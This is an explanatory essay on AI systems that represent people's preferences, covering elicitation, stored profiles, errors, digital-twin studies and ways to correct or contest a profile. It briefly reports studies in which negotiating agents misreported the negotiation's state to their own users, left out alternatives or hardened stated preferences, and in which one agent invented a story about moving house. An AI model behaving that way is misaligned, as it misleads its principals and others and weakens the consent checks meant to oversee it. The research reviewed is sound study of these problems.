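# Letting people contest an AI system's model of their own preferences

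## What does it mean for an AI to represent someone's preferences?

An AI representative is an AI system that states or acts on a person's preferences when dealing with other people or systems. It may negotiate with a seller's software, answer a public consultation, or vote in a meeting that its user cannot attend. The person it represents is the principal. The preference profile is the system's information about what the principal wants, whether held as sentences, numbers or learned weights inside a model. Recommender systems have kept such profiles for decades, but large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, now put them to wider use. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) describes a shift from "answering" to "acting", often on vague instructions that leave the system considerable discretion.

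People who hand over a task in this way seldom mean to hand over everything. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed adults on 45 everyday and work scenarios, and respondents distinguished how much of a task the AI should do from who should keep authority over it. Their written answers tended to favour letting the AI do much of the work while a person kept oversight, approval or the final say. That arrangement only works if people can challenge what their profile contains, or anything the AI did based on it, and get a response. A challenge also requires some idea of what the AI should have done instead.

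### Ana and the cooperative's budget

Suppose Ana's housing cooperative of forty flats has €60,000 to spend this year. The money can pay either to insulate the roof or to repair the lift and replant the courtyard. The members decide in writing over two weeks in September. Each sends in an opinion, a mediating program drafts a budget, the members comment on the draft, and then they vote on a revised version. Ana is travelling, so her AI representative takes part for her. Its involvement has four stages, and an error can occur at any of them.

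Representing Ana's preferences starts with elicitation, or finding out what she wants. In April the representative interviewed her. She ranked the roof first, the courtyard second and the lift last, since she always took the stairs, and she said she would like the monthly charge to stay where it was, "if we can manage that". A different interview might have drawn different answers from her. Low and Duys (2026) built Habermolt, a public platform on which people's agents deliberate for them. In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, they give the example of a parent considering a proposed ban on social media for under-15s. A question about children's mental health online inclines the parent towards the ban, while a question about whether the state should decide what teenagers do online inclines the same parent against it. They offer this as an illustration and report no measured effect,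 but survey designers will recognise the problem.

The second stage is the stored profile. The representative keeps some of what Ana said, compresses some and drops the rest. It then leaves the profile unchanged as her life goes on.

When the representative makes a statement or votes in September, it can distort Ana's preferences even if its profile of her is accurate. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 11,200 negotiations between LLM agents, some with a simulated user whom the agent could consult. One such user described a preference as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", and the agent told the other side that it was "non-negotiable". Agents hardened preferences in this way in 2.9% of runs without a user and 17.4% of runs with one, and doing so was only weakly related to getting a better deal. If Ana's representative writes to her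 neighbours that she "will not accept" a higher charge, her profile could still record her view correctly, so she would have nothing to correct there.

The last step is aggregation, in which a rule combines forty people's statements into one budget. A mediator may pass over Ana's comment because it is unusual, or the total may look right while her part of it is wrong. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), a thesis on using LLMs to infer citizens' policy preferences, reports that inferred preferences improved estimates of collective opinion when the sample of real answers was small, although accuracy varied from citizen to citizen. A cooperative could therefore learn more about its membership as a whole from a set of representatives even if Ana's is mistaken, and nobody would notice the error by looking at the totals.

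### Four kinds of error

Where an error enters is one matter. What sort of error it is largely determines what Ana would have to do about it.

The simplest error is to misread an answer. Ana said "if we can manage that", but the profile reads "opposes any rise in the monthly charge". The hardening that Pan and colleagues observed is also a misreading, but it happens late. A system can also learn a preference correctly and then neglect or contradict it. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) distinguishes this from failing to elicit the preference, and lists it among the most frequent mistakes its models made.

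A record of someone's preferences can be accurate at first and later become outdated. In June Ana asked the same assistant for exercises to do after a knee operation. She never mentioned the lift, but somebody recovering from knee surgery may well care about it more than she did in April. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested LLMs on 400 cases of this type, such as a person who cycles to work and later reports a broken leg. The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2% of the questions correctly. Where a change in one part of life undermined a belief about another, as with Ana's knee, that model recognised the old belief as obsolete in 69% of cases when the question raised it directly, but in only 14% when the question took it for granted. So if the mediator were to write "since Ana takes the stairs, would she accept a delay to the lift?", her representative would probably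 accept the premise. This problem looks fixable. Chao and colleagues built a memory system that checks which older entries each new piece of information invalidates, and it raised a much weaker model's accuracy from 8.7% to 68.0%.

The third kind arises where Ana has expressed no view and the model supplies one for her. She ranked three projects, with the roof first. Her ranking does not settle whether she wants the roof more than the courtyard and the lift together, which is the choice the cooperative faces. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) put questions of this form to four models. All four almost always chose the bundle containing the highest-ranked item, even when the choice was between one item and twenty, and they rarely flagged this as an assumption. By that rule, a model would report that Ana prefers the roof.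 Offering a "not enough information" option helped on some tasks, but it also led one model to choose that option when the stated preferences did determine the answer.

Gaps in a model's information about a person may be very common. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026), a model interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each and then predicted their answers to moral and social dilemmas. For 85% of the wrong predictions, an AI auditor found nothing in the transcript that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. In the few cases where the model had the relevant passage but reasoned badly from it, it tended to assume that people would follow rules and keep the peace.

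Finally, a representative can apply a true preference where it does not fit. Ana buys the cheapest version of everything when she shops for herself, but that does not mean she wants the cheapest contractor for a roof that forty households depend on. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong et al., 2026) tested models that had a memory of a user's tastes by asking them to write to third parties. For example, a user who likes jokes and emojis in chat might need to ask a court clerk for a filing extension. GPT-5.2 applied preferences it should have held back in 41% of cases, and Gemini 3 Pro did so in 86%. Instructing the models to use only the preferences that suited the task lowered these rates to 22% and 13%, respectively.

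Models seem to apply irrelevant preferences even when they can recognise them as irrelevant. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (Jang, Jun and Lee, 2026) asked models only to label each stored preference as applicable or not, and Gemma 4 31B correctly rejected 99% of the inapplicable ones. When it had to write the message using the same test material, those preferences came through almost in full, with a leakage score of 9.44 out of 10. Merely including an instruction to write an answer pushed the models' judgements towards applying whatever was in memory.

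It is hard to say which of the four errors would trouble Ana most in practice. Su and colleagues mostly found missing information. In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that in three memory systems, 61–62% of errors came after the system had retrieved the relevant memory. But they constructed their cases so that a relevant memory existed, whereas Su and colleagues started from a general interview and asked about specific dilemmas. Neither design shows how common each error is in ordinary use. Several of the tested models are also no longer the newest, so the percentages will probably become outdated sooner than the distinctions between the four types of error.

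### Recommending to Ana and speaking for her

Suppose the system also uses the same profile to suggest films to Ana, and the profile wrongly includes a love of westerns. When the system suggests one, she spends a few seconds picking something else, and her choice gives the system evidence that the profile is wrong.

In the cooperative, the representative's audience is other people, most of whom cannot tell when it is wrong. They read that Ana opposes any rise in the charge and adjust what they propose. Someone who hoped to win her support for the lift never proposes it, and correcting the profile when she returns will not undo that. Her neighbours may also think she is stingy. Jang and colleagues similarly argue that forgetting a preference makes a system less helpful, whereas applying one in the wrong context shows unwanted or sensitive material to people the user never meant to reach.

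The Collective Intelligence Project, which runs surveys across some 70 countries and is studying whether AI agents can represent people, argues that a slight misunderstanding can also compound as many agents repeatedly respond to each other. This is a prediction about systems larger than any yet studied closely, and some group procedures reduce individual errors instead. There is more direct evidence that errors affect what agents do as well as what they say. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) reports tests in which giving agents a memory of accurate personal facts made them more likely to choose the wrong settings for actions they carried out.

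### The outcome Ana would have produced

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Tessler and colleagues (2025) define a representative as faithful if it leads the group to an outcome equivalent to the one that the person's own participation would have produced. This differs from the natural standard, imitation, which requires the representative to write what the person would have written.

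To state this exactly, let π* be the participants' real behaviour, meaning the probability of each thing they might say in each situation, and let π̃ be the behaviour of the same group with a model in place of one or more members. A mechanism τ, such as a mediator or a voting rule, turns behaviour into an outcome ω. A function Q assigns each outcome a value for every participant. Their measure is

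D(π*, π̃) = max over τ and Q of L( E[Q(ω)] under π* and τ, E[Q(ω)] under π̃ and τ )

where E is the expected value and L is a measure of the distance between the two results. The maximum picks out the mechanism and the valuation, from whatever range one is willing to consider, that show the substitute at its worst. Jarrett and colleagues call the quantity "representativity", a slightly confusing name, since a perfect representative scores zero.

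How strict this requirement is depends on which valuations are allowed. If Q can be any function, the substitute must give every possible budget the same probability as the original does. If Q measures only the members' satisfaction, the substitute can produce a different budget that satisfies each member just as much.

Jarrett and colleagues consider copying a person's words both "too strong" and "too weak" as a test of representation. It is too strong because much of what people say doesn't affect the result. Ana may open every message with a remark about the weather, but if the mediator responds only to her views on the roof, her representative can omit the remark without changing the outcome. Jarrett and colleagues prove that exact copies form a subset of the behaviours that preserve outcomes, and a strictly smaller one whenever some part of what people say has no bearing on the value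 of the result. The test is too weak because small errors grow over several rounds. A the representative's slight misstatement of Ana's opinion changes the draft, the changed draft leads to a different comment, and the gap widens. An exact copy would avoid this problem, but any representative one can actually train will be a near-copy.

They then tested the idea on data from an earlier study in which groups of three to five people in the UK debated political questions through an AI mediator. Participants had written opinions and criticised a draft consensus statement, which the mediator then revised. Jarrett and colleagues trained models to write only the criticism, given the person's real opinion on the question and their writing on other questions. For participants not seen in training, they replaced either one person's criticism or the whole group's with the models' versions, and had the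 mediator write a new final statement. Participants' estimated agreement with the result fell significantly when untrained models wrote the criticisms, but little or not at all when trained models did. Models that knew only someone's demographic details predicted the real criticisms much less well than models that had read the person's other contributions.

This evidence is encouraging but limited, and Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge most of the limits. The representatives took over only one step and were given the person's own opinion. Another model estimated agreement, and no participant judged the new statements. Jarrett and colleagues intended the work for simulating group decisions and did not recommend it as a replacement for human accountability.

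When a model-written substitute replaced a single criticism, a separate AI judge rated the resulting statements about equally close to the original, whichever model had written the substitute. Jarrett and colleagues attribute this to the mediator, which tended to disregard outlying criticisms. A bad representative can therefore do well on an outcome test because one person has little influence on the result. In a forty-member vote, Ana's representative could vote against her wishes and usually not change the result. Taking the maximum over mechanisms guards against this in principle, provided the range includes rules under which her input decides the result, but the experiment used only one mediator. The outcome standard should therefore be paired with a standard of fidelity, which is how closely the representative's statements and choices match those Ana would have made. If it told forty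 households something false about her, she has a grievance regardless of what they decided about the roof.

Both standards treat the representative as a delegate, which does what the principal would do. A trustee does what it judges best for the principal, and might back the lift for the sake of Ana's knee even if she would have voted for the roof. The two roles are easy to confuse. The Collective Intelligence Project, for example, describes its proposed agent as a "delegate" that makes sure other agents act in the person's "best interest". Which role should take priority when they conflict is a separate dispute, but the answer determines what counts as an error.

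### Correction, override and revocation

Suppose Ana does discover that something is wrong. She corrects her profile by deleting "opposes any rise in the monthly charge" and writing that she would accept a modest rise for the lift. This is meant to alter the system's future behaviour, but it doesn't change the comment her neighbours read last week. Expressing doubt doesn't count as a correction, and it can make the system's answers worse. When Xiang and colleagues asked one model "Are you sure?" to make it reconsider its answers, its average performance fell in all four memory set-ups they tried.

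An override replaces one decision with the principal's own. Ana learns that her representative is about to vote for the roof and votes for the lift and the courtyard herself, without changing the profile. Pan and colleagues used a similar safeguard in their negotiations, requiring a user who was present to consent before any deal closed. This safeguard depends on the user having accurate information, but in about 13% of those runs the agent misreported the state of the negotiation to its own user or left out an important alternative.

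Revocation withdraws the representative's authority to act, as when Ana tells the cooperative to accept no more votes from it. She can do this even if the profile is flawless, because accuracy does not confer authority. Low and Duys acknowledge the worry that being able to predict a person's preferences does not give an agent a mandate to act on them. Revoking that mandate in October does not by itself cancel the vote the representative cast in September.

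## How well do these models match people, and can people tell when they do not?

Ana can correct her profile or override a vote only if she finds out that something is wrong. Whether she does depends on how far her representative departs from her views and how visible the difference is to her. Most of the evidence on how far representatives depart from people's views comes from research on digital twins, LLMs that are given information about one real person and then answer questions as that person. Researchers mostly want twins as cheap survey respondents, but a twin's task is much like the one Ana's representative has in September, which is to say what she thinks about something nobody has asked her.

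### Predicting kinds of people

In an early attempt, *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) used 8,719 choices that 267 volunteers had made between pairs of policy proposals from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro, the two main candidates in Brazil's 2022 presidential election. They fine-tuned six LLMs on half of the volunteers and had them predict the choices of the other half from age, sex, education, location and political orientation. The best model got 77% right and the next three 69–70%, compared with 50% for guessing. The models usually beat a "bundle rule", which assumes that people on the left always pick Lula's proposals and conservatives always pick Bolsonaro's. They also correctly predicted 65–77% of the choices between two proposals from the same candidate, which can't be predicted from party loyalty. All six were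 more accurate for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and for people with a degree than for those without.

These models had no data on individual voters' opinions, so two voters of the same age, sex, education, city and politics would get identical predictions. The result therefore concerns kinds of voter rather than individuals. Such predictions can still be enough to estimate what a whole group wants. In this study, reported in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, the choices of 5% of the volunteers accounted for about 30% of the variation in how popular the proposals were with everyone, and adding the model's predictions raised that to about 75%.

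The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) has since proposed a benchmark that directly tests models' predictions about groups. In *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework*, a model receives a demographic profile, such as urban American women aged 18 to 25, along with that group's answers to some earlier survey questions. It must predict what share of the group will choose each answer to a new question, and it is scored on how close it comes to the shares among real respondents. The benchmark also compares performance across populations to show whether a model represents some worse than others. CIP's post describes the method but gives no results. CIP offers the benchmark partly as grounds for trusting an agent to negotiate on one's behalf, but a test of groups cannot support that much, because a model might predict correctly that 70% of Ana's neighbours favour the roof and still be wrong about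 which neighbours do.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) make the same point in *Item-Mean Surrogates*. Randomly shuffling a perfect set of predictions among the same people would leave every average and spread unchanged but give most people someone else's answer. Of the 52 empirical papers they reviewed that applied LLM predictions of human answers, only six compared the predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions.

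### What a twin adds to the average answer

The largest test of individual twins is *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025). Its 1,784 participants had already spent an average of about two and a half hours answering more than 500 questions about demographics, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. Peng and colleagues gave each person's answers to GPT-4.1 and ran 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes, on both the people and their twins. The topics ranged from sharing news articles to algorithmic hiring.

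They scored the twins on accuracy and correlation. Accuracy is one minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale's range. On a seven-point scale, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 0.833. Correlation, computed across people for each outcome, measures whether people who gave higher answers have twins that did too.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation |
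|---|---|---|
| The person's full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Two and a half hours of questions thus made the model almost no more accurate than one given no information about the person, and not significantly more accurate than one given 14 demographic facts. The questions did improve the correlation, though a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. Peng and colleagues show how correlation can improve without accuracy, using the example of two people who rate themselves 2 and 4. Twins that answer 3 and 5 are each one point off, just like twins that answer 3 and 3, but they get the order right. Ana's representative might likewise predict correctly that she minds a higher charge more than her neighbour does, without being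 able to predict whether either of them would vote against it.

Earlier studies of digital twins seemed much more encouraging. One used the same panel of people and reported that twins were 88% as accurate as the participants themselves were when they answered the same questions again. Ahn and colleagues rebuilt that evaluation and added a simple baseline that predicts the average of everyone else's answers, using no information about the person. The twins scored 89.0% and the baseline scored 92.6%. The baseline also beat the LLM in the three other datasets they examined.

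To see what the twins were missing, Ahn and colleagues split each answer into four parts:

answer of person p to question i = m(i) + a(p) + b(p, i) + e

Here m(i) is the average answer to the question, a(p) is the person's general tendency to answer higher or lower than others, b(p, i) is that person's particular view on that question, and e is noise that changes from one occasion to the next. A single answer cannot separate b from e, but about 2,000 people had answered the same questions twice, roughly four weeks apart. General tendency accounted for 6.4% of the variation around the average answer, particular views for 54.8% and noise for 38.8%. The twins recovered about a tenth of the particular views, while a person's own earlier answer recovered 58%. Ana's opinion of the lift, which the cooperative most needs to hear, belongs to b, the part that twins captured worst.

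On ten items about support for policies, the particular views that the twins recovered made up 13.4% of the variation around the average, compared with 0.4% on the remaining items. The evidence for civic uses is mixed, though, because Peng and colleagues found lower correlations on political outcomes than on others.

More capable models did not solve the problem in these tests. Ahn and colleagues rescored the released predictions of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro on 18 of the 19 studies, and neither matched GPT-4.1. Training a model further on human answers made the twins differ from one another almost as much as people do, raising their typical spread from 63% to 93% of the human spread. But those twins recovered less of each person's particular views than before, so most of the added variety did not match how the people actually differed.

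The models err partly because the records lack the information needed to predict some answers. Peng and colleagues gave the same records to a standard machine-learning method and also let it learn from up to 650 other participants' answers to the question being predicted, but its correlation stayed below 0.29. Similarly, Su and colleagues seldom found anything in an hour's interview that would have settled the questions their model got wrong. The LLMs also failed to use some of the information they had. A simple regression that Ahn and colleagues fitted to the records, again using other people's answers, explained two to three times as much of the individual variation as the twins did.

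Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) report the most favourable recent result in *Synthetic Personalities*. They built twins of 500 members of a German household panel from up to 766 of each person's answers and tested them on 183 other questions. The best correlation was 0.59, three times the figure in Peng and colleagues' studies. The same model reached only 0.30 when given just basic demographics. The best accuracy was 78.8%, but they did not compare their twins with the average human answer, which weakens the accuracy figure but does not affect the correlation.

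So individual twins can work much better than the American results suggest. The kind of question probably explains much of the difference. The German panel asks mostly about work, housing, income, family and migration, and fewer than 4% of the test questions concerned attitudes, values or personality. It is much easier to predict someone's housing situation from their other answers than to predict their view on a courtyard.

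Kinzinger and Hartmann also found that storing a person's answers word for word gave higher accuracy than storing an LLM-written summary, by up to 9.8 percentage points when the model had the full record. One woman had chosen the lowest of six options, "does not apply at all", when asked whether she gets annoyed if others take her attention away. The summary said that she does not get annoyed, which would have been equally true of someone who had chosen the second-lowest option. Peng and colleagues lost almost no accuracy with a summary that kept numerical scores, so the loss may come from leaving out how strong a preference is rather than from shortening the record.

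### Which way the errors run

If twins' mistakes were random, they would at least point in different directions. Peng and colleagues found five distortions that make them partly predictable.

Peng and colleagues call the most basic problem insufficient individuation. The twins' answers varied less than the humans' in 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average a twin's answer was closer to the answer of a model given no personal information than to that of the person it represented. It was closer still to the answer of a model given only the person's demographics, which Peng and colleagues call stereotyping. But of the three models that Kinzinger and Hartmann tested, only one produced too little variety. Another produced about the right amount, and the third slightly too much.

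When shrinkage does occur, it affects unusual people most. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had four older models fill in a personality questionnaire based on people's Facebook posts. For people with very high or very low scores, the models often stayed near the middle of the scale, or did well at one end and badly at the other. A related distortion is representation bias. In Peng and colleagues' studies, twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, and moderate politics and religious attendance. The members most likely to need a correction may therefore be those whose views are already furthest from the cooperative's norm.

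The remaining two distortions push everyone's twin the same way. First, the twins had ideological leanings. Their answers showed more trust in other people than their humans' answers did, more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare, and more acceptance of algorithmic hiring and targeted advertising. Second, the twins were hyper-rational. Their answers drew on facts their humans didn't know, and they chose the textbook answer more often. In a new experiment on whether people stick with a default option, the twins didn't show the effect, but they showed it strongly in a famous version that was probably in the model's training data. Knowing more than Ana about service charges would help a trustee, and Peng and colleagues suggest that twins may be more useful as informed advisers than as copies. But a delegate that votes as Ana would if she were better informed misreports her actual views.

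### Twelve people and their energy agents

People might catch such errors if they helped to build the representative and could inspect it. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) tried this with 12 people in the UK, using household energy as the subject. Each filled in a survey about their values, personality, home and circumstances, and GPT-5 turned the answers into a description. In an interview of about an hour, the participants corrected and extended it. They often toned down flattering claims, and they added things the survey had missed, such as a health condition that made turning the heating down a problem. Then they answered three energy scenarios and compared their answers with the agent's. Where the two differed markedly, their comments went into the description and the agent answered again.

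Afterwards the participants and their agents separately answered a new set of scenarios. Ten of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent did a good job of representing their preferences, one somewhat agreed, and one strongly disagreed. The participants had not seen their agents' answers to the new scenarios.

Agreement on those scenarios ranged from almost none for some participants to complete for others. The agents also differed from the people as a group. When asked whether they supported or opposed a proposal, people sometimes chose "neither", but the agents never did, and they gave "strong" answers more often. When one question asked for a number, people's answers varied widely, while the agents' clustered around the middle of the scale. In their explanations, people mentioned a sick child or a television programme, while agents tended to mention choice and transparency.

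One example is a proposal to slow the charging of electric cars when renewable power is scarce. Whenever an agent and its human took opposite sides, the agent was in favour and the human against. The people worried about needing the car in a hurry, while the agents, whose descriptions contained nothing about car charging, wrote about the benefits to the grid.

Corrections carried over unevenly to new cases. The agents strongly tended not to oppose a social tariff, a cheaper energy rate for struggling households, until their descriptions of participants stated explicitly that they preferred other kinds of help. After one participant's agent was corrected in this way, it opposed a new proposal that involved such a tariff, citing the preference, but the participant was neutral on that proposal.

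Fell uses the term "overtrust engine" for what produced the participants' confidence, and describes several parts of it. One is the testing. The interview covered only a few cases, and failures were repaired along the way, so most participants left having last seen the agent get things right, and nothing showed them the limits of what had been tested. Another is the Barnum effect, the tendency to accept a general statement as a personal one when it is presented as being about oneself. An agent that appeals to fairness and choice will sound right to many people, and these participants may have found the generalities more convincing because they had watched their own details go into it.

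Participants also seemed to want the agent to succeed. They were delighted when it matched them, and may have given its successes more weight than its failures. Fell links this to the "IKEA effect", people's fondness for things they have helped to make. The last factor is social desirability. One participant liked the idea of tying a social tariff to the time of day because it would discourage people from watching television. The agent instead wrote about how hard some households would find it to shift their use. This was a kinder answer than the participant's own, and the participant happily accepted it, deciding that the agent had "very, very cleverly captured" what they wanted.

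An agent and its principal can therefore come to agree because the agent's position changes, the person's does, or both do. Some of these changes are surely harmless. Another participant had objected to automated control of appliances and realised, on reading the agent's answer, that the real objection was to control by somebody else. It is hard to say in general whether such a change clarifies a person's view or replaces it.

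For the same reason, Fell warns against treating the participants' later answers as the truth. People have few settled views on energy tariffs and may answer differently from one week to the next, so a mismatch is not always the agent's error. The 38.8% of noise in Ahn and colleagues' data, which came from ordinary survey questions, gives some idea of the scale of this inconsistency. Shifting opinions would make individual answers harder to predict, but they do not explain why the 12 agents resemble one another more than the 12 people do.

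The contribution of the co-design itself is less certain. Fell had no comparison group whose agents were built without their participation, so the study cannot show that taking part raised people's trust, or which part of the engine mattered most. With 12 participants and one model, it also cannot show how common the problem is. It does show that people can be very satisfied with an agent that often disagrees with them. This is awkward for CIP's idea of a "Volitional Turing Test", which an agent would pass if its principal could not tell its choices from their own. Some of Fell's participants came to prefer their agent's answer to the different one they had given, so they would have passed the agent despite the mismatch. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), many people choosing between two agents also misjudged them, handing their decisions to the one that represented them less well.

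### Worse deals that looked fair

Prices are easier to compare than opinions about energy. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how 69 of the company's employees let AI agents buy and sell belongings for them in December 2025. Claude, the company's model, interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what price. The agents, each with a $100 budget, then haggled in the company's chat system without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

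Those deals all came from agents running on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. The company also ran three other markets whose deals did not count. In two of them, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as their agent, and nobody knew which model they had. Participants completed about two more deals when they had Opus. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12. In one case, the same buyer bought the same broken folding bike from the same seller for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was.

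Participants rated deals made by the two models as equally fair, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Their satisfaction did not differ significantly either. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and ranked their results from each. Seventeen preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result, but 28 coin tosses would give a split at least this uneven about a third of the time. When ranking, they could see their results from all four markets, which nobody can do in an ordinary market.

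Some of them may have noticed and not minded, since a few dollars can matter less than getting the right bike. A bad price also doesn't show that an agent misread its principal's preferences. Haiku may have represented those preferences accurately and bargained worse. The effect on contesting is similar, though, because people who notice nothing wrong have nothing to challenge. Participants who asked for hard bargaining did no better once Anthropic accounted for their higher asking prices, so telling an agent to bargain hard would probably not have closed the gap.

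Other failures were easier to see. One agent guessed its principal's taste in snowboards well but bought him one he didn't need, because he already owned exactly the same one. While negotiating over a day out with somebody's dog, an agent made up a story about having just moved house. Anyone who read the messages could have noticed the story, but only the person the agent represented could be sure it was false.

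### Errors that all the representatives share

Ana can at least recognise a snowboard she already has, but a bias that every representative shares is harder to recognise. Suppose that 22 of the forty members want the lift and the courtyard, 18 want the roof, and each representative has a 15% chance of voting the wrong way. On average, about three votes move in each direction, and the lift and courtyard still win by roughly 21 to 19. Now suppose that the underlying model favours insulation, so that only the representatives of lift supporters make mistakes, still 15% of the time. The roof then wins by roughly 21 to 19, even though there are about half as many mistakes.

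Members cannot tell the two cases apart by looking only at their own representative's vote. A lift supporter whose representative voted for the roof sees one wrong vote and may attribute it to something she said in April. Most members see a vote they agree with. Each member might reasonably approve of their own representative, yet the cooperative would still have insulated a roof that most members did not want to pay for.

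The numbers are invented, but the evidence gives some reason to expect such leans. The twins in Peng and colleagues' studies tended towards the model's own answers, and their views on trust and technology differed in consistent directions from those of the people they modelled. Fell's agents leaned the same way on car charging. Using several different models might reduce a shared lean, though Fell notes that other researchers have found the same uniformity across a wide variety of models.

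Errors in one person's representation can disappear in the totals, but here the error shows in the totals and is hard to see in any one representation. Correcting profiles one at a time would be a slow way to find the cause, because each correction is also evidence about all the other representatives and nobody is collecting that evidence. In Fell's study, only Fell could see the tilt, because only Fell had the answers of all 12 people and all 12 agents. The cooperative could do something similar by asking a few randomly chosen members to answer for themselves and checking whether their representatives differ from them in a consistent direction.

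## How can a person see and change what the system believes about them?

A sample of members can reveal an error that many representatives share, but an error that concerns only Ana has to be found in her own profile, and she is best placed to find it. Designers have given people four degrees of control over such a profile: looking at it, editing it, arguing with the system about it, and building it themselves. Designers of educational software tried most of these long before AI representatives existed.

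### Opening the learner model

Tutoring programs keep a record of what each student seems to know, called a learner model, and use it to choose the next exercise or explanation. An open learner model is one the student can also see. *Open Learner Models as Drivers for Metacognitive Processes* (Bull and Kay, 2013) connects seeing the model with students' reflection on their own learning.

Some systems let students see the system's assessment of them but not change it. *AI in Education needs interpretable machine learning* (2018) describes one such tutoring system, TARDIS, which displayed its assessment of a learner's behaviour as a pie chart, next to a timeline of the signals it had detected and how it had interpreted them. Practitioners then used the display to discuss the behaviour with the learners. The timeline matters more than the pie chart because a score alone gives a student nothing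 specific to object to.

Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, developed this idea as scrutable user models, which let people examine what the system holds about them and why. A system she built with Lum in 2005 listed the evidence beside its estimates, such as which lecture slides a student had opened and for how long. Software by Czarkowski and colleagues from the same year instead highlighted the passages of a text that it had included or left out because of the student's profile, with notes such as "This was included because your level was: basic". A similar display for Ana would highlight the sentence in her representative's comment about the monthly charge, and link it to the profile entry behind it and to her words in April.

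In the account of TARDIS, "scrutable" means that learners can see the model but not change it, whereas researchers on recommender systems usually use the word to mean that people can also edit the model.

An editable learner model lets students overwrite an entry whenever they like. This is simple and gives them full control, but students can be wrong about what they know. When 110 children aged 10 to 12 could propose changes to a biology program's estimates of their knowledge, they tended to raise the estimates. Some of them were no doubt right, but a program that accepts every change cannot distinguish accurate corrections from mistaken ones, which is one reason designers turned to negotiation.

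### Settling a disagreement with evidence

Mr Collins, a program that Bull and Pain described in 1995, taught language students where to place pronouns. For each type of sentence, it recorded its own estimate of the student's understanding and the student's confidence, and showed both figures in a table. When the figures differed, either the student or the program could open a discussion. Both had the same options, including challenging a figure, offering evidence, asking for an explanation and suggesting a compromise.

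Suppose the program, Mr Collins, had a figure of 3, on a scale where lower numbers meant greater confidence, and the student tried to change it to 1. The program replied that this level of confidence was too high and listed the student's last five attempts with the errors marked, including a missing hyphen and word orders probably carried over from Spanish. The student could then accept the program's figure, ask for its justification, settle on 2, or offer a justification of their own, such as having done some reading that the program had no record of. If the two figures still differed, the program stored both and continued to display them.

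In this exchange, the program has to show its evidence, which lets the student spot a misreading, and the student can add facts that the program lacked. In other designs, the student supports a challenge by taking a test. *AI in Education needs interpretable machine learning* describes a system by Mabbott and Bull in which a student registers a disagreement and proposes a change. If the system doesn't accept the change, the student can still get it accepted by answering a series of targeted questions.

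Designers disagreed about who should decide when a student challenged a system's model of them and the evidence didn't settle it. EER-Tutor, a program for teaching database design, changed its model only if the student's answers supported the challenge. In xOLM, the student's challenge succeeded, and in EI-OSM, the teacher decided.

The evaluations were small but encouraging. The nine students who tried Mr Collins challenged entries they disagreed with, and most were positive about being challenged in return. In a study of CALMsystem, 25 children aged 10 and 11 saw smiley faces that represented their understanding of science topics. Some could only look at the faces, while others could also argue about them with a chatbot. Both groups became better at judging their own knowledge, but those who could argue improved significantly more.

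That last result shows how much knowledge and preferences differ. A child who moves towards the program's estimate has usually learned something, but if Ana moves towards her representative's account of her, as some of Fell's participants did, she may just have given in. A quiz also can't establish whether she would accept a higher monthly charge. The representative can cite what she said in April, or ask her to choose between two plans with stated prices, but her statement today is more than another piece of evidence, because the profile is meant to record what she wants.

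For preferences, the more useful half of negotiation is probably the system showing its evidence. If it displays the words "if we can manage that" next to the entry "opposes any rise", Ana can see the mistake at once. Making her prove her correction is harder to justify as a way to improve accuracy, although it might discourage people from gaming the system. Where a person's statements and past choices conflict, it seems worth keeping both versions, as Mr Collins did.

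### Recommendations from a readable paragraph

Most recommender systems represent each person as a vector, a list of numbers learned from ratings and clicks. None of the numbers stands for a preference such as a dislike of westerns, so the user has no specific entry to contest. *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (Radlinski, Balog and colleagues, 2022) proposes replacing the vector with a paragraph of ordinary language, short and clear enough for the user to review and edit. The system would base its recommendations on that paragraph alone. This is essential because, if the system also used a hidden vector, a user could delete a sentence and still get the same films.

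They illustrate the idea with a viewer who rated *The Hangover*, *Saving Private Ryan* and *Memento* badly. A system might summarise this as a dislike of romantic comedies, war films and complicated plots. The viewer corrects the summary to say that they dislike drunken behaviour and young people's antics, but welcome more refined romantic comedies. Both descriptions fit the ratings, and only the viewer knows which is right. After the correction, *Roman Holiday* appears among the recommendations.

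Text can also describe things that past behaviour doesn't reveal, such as what somebody would like to watch more of. An earlier system by Balog and others turned keywords into sentences like "You don't like X unless Y", but users could only remove parts of them, whereas free text allows any change. A longer paragraph captures more of a person's tastes but takes more effort to check.

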